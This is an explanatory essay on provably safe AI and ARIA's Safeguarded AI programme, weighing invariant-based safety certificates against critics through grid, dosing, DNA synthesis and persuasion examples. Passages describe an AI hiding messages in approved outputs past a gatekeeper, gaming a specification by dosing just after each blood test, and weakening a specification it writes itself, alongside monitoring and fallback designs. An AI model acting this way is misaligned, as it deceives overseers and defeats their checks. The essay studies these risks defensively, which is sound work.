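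The plan has changed. In April 2025 nine teams were starting work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that it was ending a separate strand, which would have trained specialised AI models. General-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved that strand's £18 million into mathematical tools. It also cancelled a second funding round for "cyber-physical" systems, in which software controls physical equipment, but let existing projects finish.

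Nora Ammann took over as director in 2026 (ARIA, 2026), and the applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects sharing £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The projects work in eight-week sprints so that their goals can keep up with the AI tools, according to ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. The programme ends in late 2027.

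ARIA made the change because the original plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and it considers that assumption falsified. In her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Both reasons concern whether people will use a gatekeeper, rather than any error in the mathematics.

### The argument in four premises

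The case for writing safety specifications as invariants has four premises:

1. Nobody can predict the long-run effects of actions in a chaotic world.
2. Some harms consist in leaving a set that a few measurable quantities describe.
3. For these harms, designers can certify a condition on each action even if their model contains bounded errors.
4. Designers can make the AI system's actions obey that condition.

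If all four are true, designers can prevent these harms without forecasting each action's consequences. The argument covers only these harms.

The first premise is too strong. In the Lorenz equations, long-run averages are predictable even though individual states are not, and many effects of actions do not depend on chaotic variables. The argument requires only the weaker claim that some harmful effects cannot be usefully forecast.

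Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection to their proposal that chaos might make an accurate world model impossible. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on some assumptions about the world. They also argue that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model.

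This last reply is weaker than it looks. An AI could carry out a long plan in a world that neither it nor a verifier could forecast, just as a driver can reach a distant city by reacting to traffic without forecasting it. But an invariant can also be enforced by reacting to the present state, so chaos is a much smaller problem for it than for a long prediction.

The third premise holds when the certificate's margin exceeds the model's error at every relevant state. Whether this is achievable depends on the harm, and the four cases below differ widely.

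| Harm | Permitted set | Who measures it | Is a certificate conceivable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failure | Frequency within limits, with power in reserve | The grid operator, continuously | Yes, for losses up to a stated size |
| Drug overdose | Concentration in the blood below a limit | A hospital, with occasional blood tests | Yes, for patients within stated ranges |
| Release of a pathogen | Every DNA sequence made so far is on an approved list | The synthesis machine | Yes for the machine, no for the list |
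| Large-scale persuasion | None agreed | Nobody | Only for substitutes, such as the number of messages |

### Power-grid frequency

Generators across a grid spin in step, at a rate that sets the frequency of the electricity. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of their rotation and they slow down. Their stored energy E is proportional to the square of the frequency f, so a power shortfall P changes the frequency at the rate

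df/dt = −fP/(2E).

Suppose that f is 50 Hz, E is 200 gigajoules and the equipment is safe between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. The loss of a 1.5-gigawatt power station then lowers the frequency by 0.19 Hz per second. An AI system controls a large fleet of batteries, which can replace the lost power within one second. Two conditions on its actions are enough to keep the frequency in the safe range after such a loss. It must keep the frequency within 0.3 Hz of 50 Hz in ordinary operation, and it must always hold back 1.5 gigawatts of battery power, with enough charge to last until other power stations take over. If the station fails when the frequency is already at 49.7 Hz, the lowest value allowed in ordinary operation, the frequency falls to 49.51 Hz.

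The certificate does not depend on predicting when a station will fail. If the stored energy might be 20% lower than the operator believes, the frequency could fall by 0.23 Hz, and tightening the first limit from 0.3 to 0.26 Hz restores the guarantee. The certificate does not cover a second failure before the reserve is available again. A grid can also fail because of voltage problems or overloaded lines while its frequency looks normal, so voltage and line loading need their own conditions.

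A real grid has far more variables, and the AI controller may be a neural network. Ammann expects a direct proof of stability may then be intractable. In her thesis, she proposes training a second network to act as a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function. The grid is the best suited of the four cases to an invariant, yet ARIA's cancelled funding round was for physical systems of this general type.

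### Drug dosing

Suppose an AI system decides when to inject a drug that is dangerous above 20 milligrams per litre of blood. A dose d raises the concentration by d/V, where V is the volume through which the drug spreads, and the body then gradually removes the drug. For the patients being treated, V is between 25 and 40 litres and the drug's half-life is between 4 and 12 hours.

The checking program keeps a running upper estimate of the concentration. The estimate uses the smallest volume, so each dose raises it as much as possible, and the longest half-life, so it falls as slowly as possible. The program permits a dose only if the estimate stays at or below 20. The true concentration can never exceed the estimate, so it also stays at or below 20, whatever schedule the AI proposes.

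This caution can leave a patient undertreated. With one injection every 12 hours, the rule permits 250 milligrams each time. A patient with a volume of 40 litres and a half-life of 4 hours would then reach a peak of only 7.1 milligrams per litre. If the drug needs a peak of 8 milligrams per litre to work, this patient is safe from an overdose but the illness goes untreated. Solving this requires measurements of the patient, not a better proof. If blood tests establish the patient's volume and half-life to within about 10%, the permitted dose rises to about 600 milligrams and the peak to about 17 milligrams per litre.

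The certificate also depends on the stated ranges. If a second drug slows elimination and the half-life becomes 24 hours, the concentration in a patient with a distribution volume of 25 litres who receives 250 milligrams every 12 hours eventually reaches 34 milligrams per litre. The running estimate would still show at most 20, and only a new blood test would reveal the error.

Good medical care involves much more than keeping one concentration within a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues include a medical example whose specification requires precise diagnosis and effective treatment, checked against a model of the human body. No short list of measurable quantities describes that goal, so the second premise is false in this case.

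### Release of a pathogen

The number of infections is a poor state variable. If each case leads to more than one new case whatever the authorities do, no permitted action can keep the number below a limit. The safe set therefore has to exclude an earlier step, such as making the pathogen.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two specifications that differ greatly in difficulty. The first requires that a DNA synthesizer provably cannot make certain pathogens. The second requires an AI agent to verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson criticizes the second, arguing that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20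 minutes.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, makes a similar objection to an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. He says their proposal for DNA synthesizers would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had never proposed to determine automatically which sequences are safe. In their proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would check only whether an order was on the list.

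Omohundro's version is an invariant with a one-line proof. If every sequence made so far is on the list and the next one is too, then every sequence made is still on the list. The proof contains no biology, because the board has to do all the biology when it compiles the list. Compiling the list is easier than developing a general theory of harm, since the board can leave out any sequence it does not understand. But a researcher with a useful new sequence then has to wait for the board to add it.

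The list must also account for combinations of permitted products, because people could join individually harmless sequences into something dangerous. Dickson's references include a paper on building an infectious horsepox virus from synthesized DNA fragments. The board would have to ensure that permitted sequences cannot be joined into a forbidden one, which is much harder to check than whether each sequence is harmless. The certificate also covers only machines that have the gatekeeper, and according to Omohundro, today's synthesizers allow anybody to make anything.

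### Large-scale persuasion

For persuasion, the argument fails at the second premise. Suppose an AI system writes to millions of voters. The harm might be that they come to believe falsehoods, that they stop thinking for themselves, or that one group gains too much influence. People disagree about which of these matter and how to measure them. Even counting falsehoods would miss some cases. Dickson points out that a true statement or a real photograph can mislead out of context, and that a developer cannot know where a user will post a chatbot's answer.

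One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anybody would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model in which any message might lead a person to believe anything is trivially sound, but the only safe action under it is to send no messages. A narrower model would permit some messages, but nobody knows how to prove that it covers every real reader.

Designers could still limit the sender by capping the number of messages, requiring a label on each one or forbidding the system to tailor messages to individuals. These limits are all easy to check, and some may reduce the harm. But a cap of 1,000 messages a day applies equally to vaccination reminders and fabricated scandals, so proving that the system obeys the cap does not prove that it avoids manipulation.

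### Holding the AI system to the condition

The fourth premise does not require anyone to understand the AI system. Hatfield-Dodds objects that even small language models have billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Omohundro agrees that verifying such networks directly is impractical. In his design, the AI can run any computation, but it must submit each solution with a proof that it meets the specification. The gatekeeper only needs to check the proof, which is quick.

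An approved solution could still carry a hidden message to a person or another program. To limit this, Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. Over 1,000 tasks, that is at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters of text. When several solutions are acceptable, designers can instead limit the information conveyed by the choice among them. With 1,000 equally acceptable solutions, each task can convey about 10 bits. However, few tasks outside mathematics and software have solutions that anyone could prove unique.

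The physical equipment must also match the proof. Dickson asks how an inspector could know that a synthesis machine is the one the proof describes, with no defects or back doors. People who use a chatbot over the internet are in a worse position because they cannot inspect the computer running it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware, and they propose tamper-proof components. Dickson replies that any such guarantee would require intensive, continuous inspection.

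Even a perfect gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems behind it. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a harmless tool becomes an agent once someone repeatedly asks it which action to take next and sends the answers to a robot. Anyone who can download a capable model can do this without a gatekeeper. A power grid's operator can control who gives the grid commands, but for persuasion and DNA synthesis, other people's systems can cause the same harm, so the fourth premise depends on laws and enforcement. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds, by analogy with the rules for new drugs. Since nobody can yet state such a bound for persuasion, a strict version of this law would ban any general system that talks to the public.

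### Harm inside the permitted set

A capable optimiser may satisfy the specification and still do damage. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A quantity that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so when an AI system searches for unusual ways to satisfy the specification.

An optimiser tends to use up safety margins. If reserve power costs money, an AI system that minimises cost will hold back exactly the required 1.5 gigawatts. It therefore operates at the edge of the permitted set, where a small error in the model does the most harm.

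When an AI system chooses the plan with the lowest estimated risk from many options, it tends to choose one whose risk has been underestimated. If a model estimates the risk of 1,000 equally risky plans with independent, normally distributed errors, the chosen plan's risk will be underestimated by 3.2 standard deviations on average. The bound on the model's largest error therefore has to cover every plan the AI could find.

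Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. This removes the incentive to game the specification itself, but the AI usually has another goal, such as low cost, that still gives it a reason to search for gaps in the specification.

Their second safeguard is to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a trusted backup if any appear. Ammann describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. Like the safety filters with a backup manoeuvre, it hands control to a simpler, more cautious controller only when the system might otherwise reach a state it can't recover from. Designers then need to verify the advanced controller only over very short periods, as short as two steps.

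Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is too harsh, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. Still, his remark shows how misleading the word "guaranteed" can be. Monitoring helps only if there is time to recover after the monitor detects a problem. A blood test can reveal rising drug levels before they become dangerous, but a test that detects an escaped pathogen comes too late to keep it contained.

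### The critics' main case

Dickson mainly argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, and that no engineer has ever proved how a machine will behave in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but proved nothing about the landing. He cites a failure rate of about 50% for past Mars missions, with software responsible for about a fifth of the risk. By that estimate, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

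He also argues that formal guarantees would require detailed data about the present state of the world. Researchers recently mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. This objection is strong against predictions of what a particular person's body or brain will do, but much weaker against an invariant. The dosing rule needs only two ranges and a starting estimate, and the Lorenz ball eventually contains the state wherever it starts.

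According to Dickson, the proponents believe they can prove failure rates of 0%. Martínez Suñé, now the science and technology lead of Safeguarded AI, replied that the specification can include a probability of harm, so the approach does not require a zero failure rate.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model to the proof means "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly. He also accuses the proponents of inconsistency, because they cite closed, well-understood systems when discussing feasibility but general AI systems that use natural language when discussing importance. He calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, though he says he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong.

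The four cases support part of this criticism. The certificates are convincing for frequency and drug concentration, where engineers and doctors already have good models, and weakest for persuasion, where advanced AI raises the newest worries. But moving a problem can make it easier. Verifying a list of DNA sequences is far easier than simulating a human body, though somebody still has to write the list. Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI would not cover every risk, but defends it as one investment among several. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks formal verification belongs in such a portfolio.

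### Predictions, probabilities and invariants

An invariant is one of several forms that a guarantee about an AI system's actions can take.

| Form of guarantee | What designers must know | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the outcome | The present state and an accurate model | Errors grow until the forecast is useless |
| Invariant | Limits on what can happen at each state in the set | None, as long as the limits hold |
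| Bound on the probability of harm | Probabilities of disturbances and model errors | The bound usually weakens |
| Short forecast with a safe fallback | An accurate short-term model and a safe set for the fallback | None, as long as each new check succeeds |

Dalrymple and colleagues show how a probabilistic guarantee weakens over time. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.6% after an hour, 92% after a day and 7.5% after 30 days. They therefore suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

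An invariant's guarantee does not weaken over time in this way, but only because we assume its limits are certain. The grid certificate holds forever if 1.5 gigawatts really is the largest possible loss. But if larger losses happen once every ten years on average, the certificate will probably fail within a few decades, and it is more accurate to state the guarantee as a probability. ARIA funds work on combining invariants with probabilistic guarantees. One team in its *Funded projects* is developing supermartingale certificates, which are functions that bound the probability of leaving a safe set when noise is unbounded.

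Limits on probability also suit cases in which some harm would happen anyway. Ammann's thesis mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing. An AI system that advises a hospital cannot keep every patient alive, but it could meet a limit on how much it adds to patients' risk of death.

Designers may still need a long-range prediction to find the right set. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate. A limit on today's temperature would be too weak because greenhouse gases cause warming that arrives later, just as a car that hasn't yet hit a wall may already be too close to stop. The permitted set would also have to limit the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. Choosing that limit requires a forecast of average temperatures decades ahead, but not of the weather on any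 particular day.

### From proving to specifying

In 2024 Dickson predicted that AI would help more with proving theorems than with modelling the world or writing specifications. He was right about proofs. AI systems have since produced machine-checked proofs as difficult as those of the Navier–Stokes blowups. For many tasks, this shifts the hard work to modelling and specification. In Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

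The shift is clearest in software, where the system is already a mathematical object and the gap between model and reality is small. Ammann points to HACMS, an American military research programme which showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. The effort of proof grew too fast with the size of the system, but AI can now do much of that work. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker's feedback is harder for an AI system to game than ordinary tests, because the code has to be correct in every case, not only those tested.

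However, the checker cannot detect a badly chosen specification. Suppose the dosing rule required only that the concentration be below 20 milligrams per litre at every scheduled blood test. An AI system could give a large injection just after each test and correctly prove that it had obeyed the rule. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) use "verification" for checking a system against its specification and "validation" for asking whether the specification meets people's needs. Stronger provers help directly only with verification.

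Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems can also help with validation, by criticising specifications and finding cases in which two candidate versions disagree. Such a search would quickly find the patient who receives an overdose between tests. But an AI system that both writes the specification and proves that its work satisfies it can make its task easier by weakening the specification. The system described earlier that writes certificates with a language model avoids this because the model cannot change the statement it has to prove.

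Modelling is still slow, partly because the information it needs is in people's heads. One Safeguarded AI team interviewed more than 80 professionals about pharmaceutical supply chains before it could build its models and choose where to apply them.

In the simplified grid and dosing examples, each proof takes a few lines. The main difficulty is setting the numbers it uses, such as the largest loss of power or the longest half-life. Measurements and records can supply some of these numbers, but others are choices about how much risk to accept. For example, a proof can establish that 1.5 gigawatts of reserve covers the loss of one power station, but people must decide whether to pay for enough to cover two.
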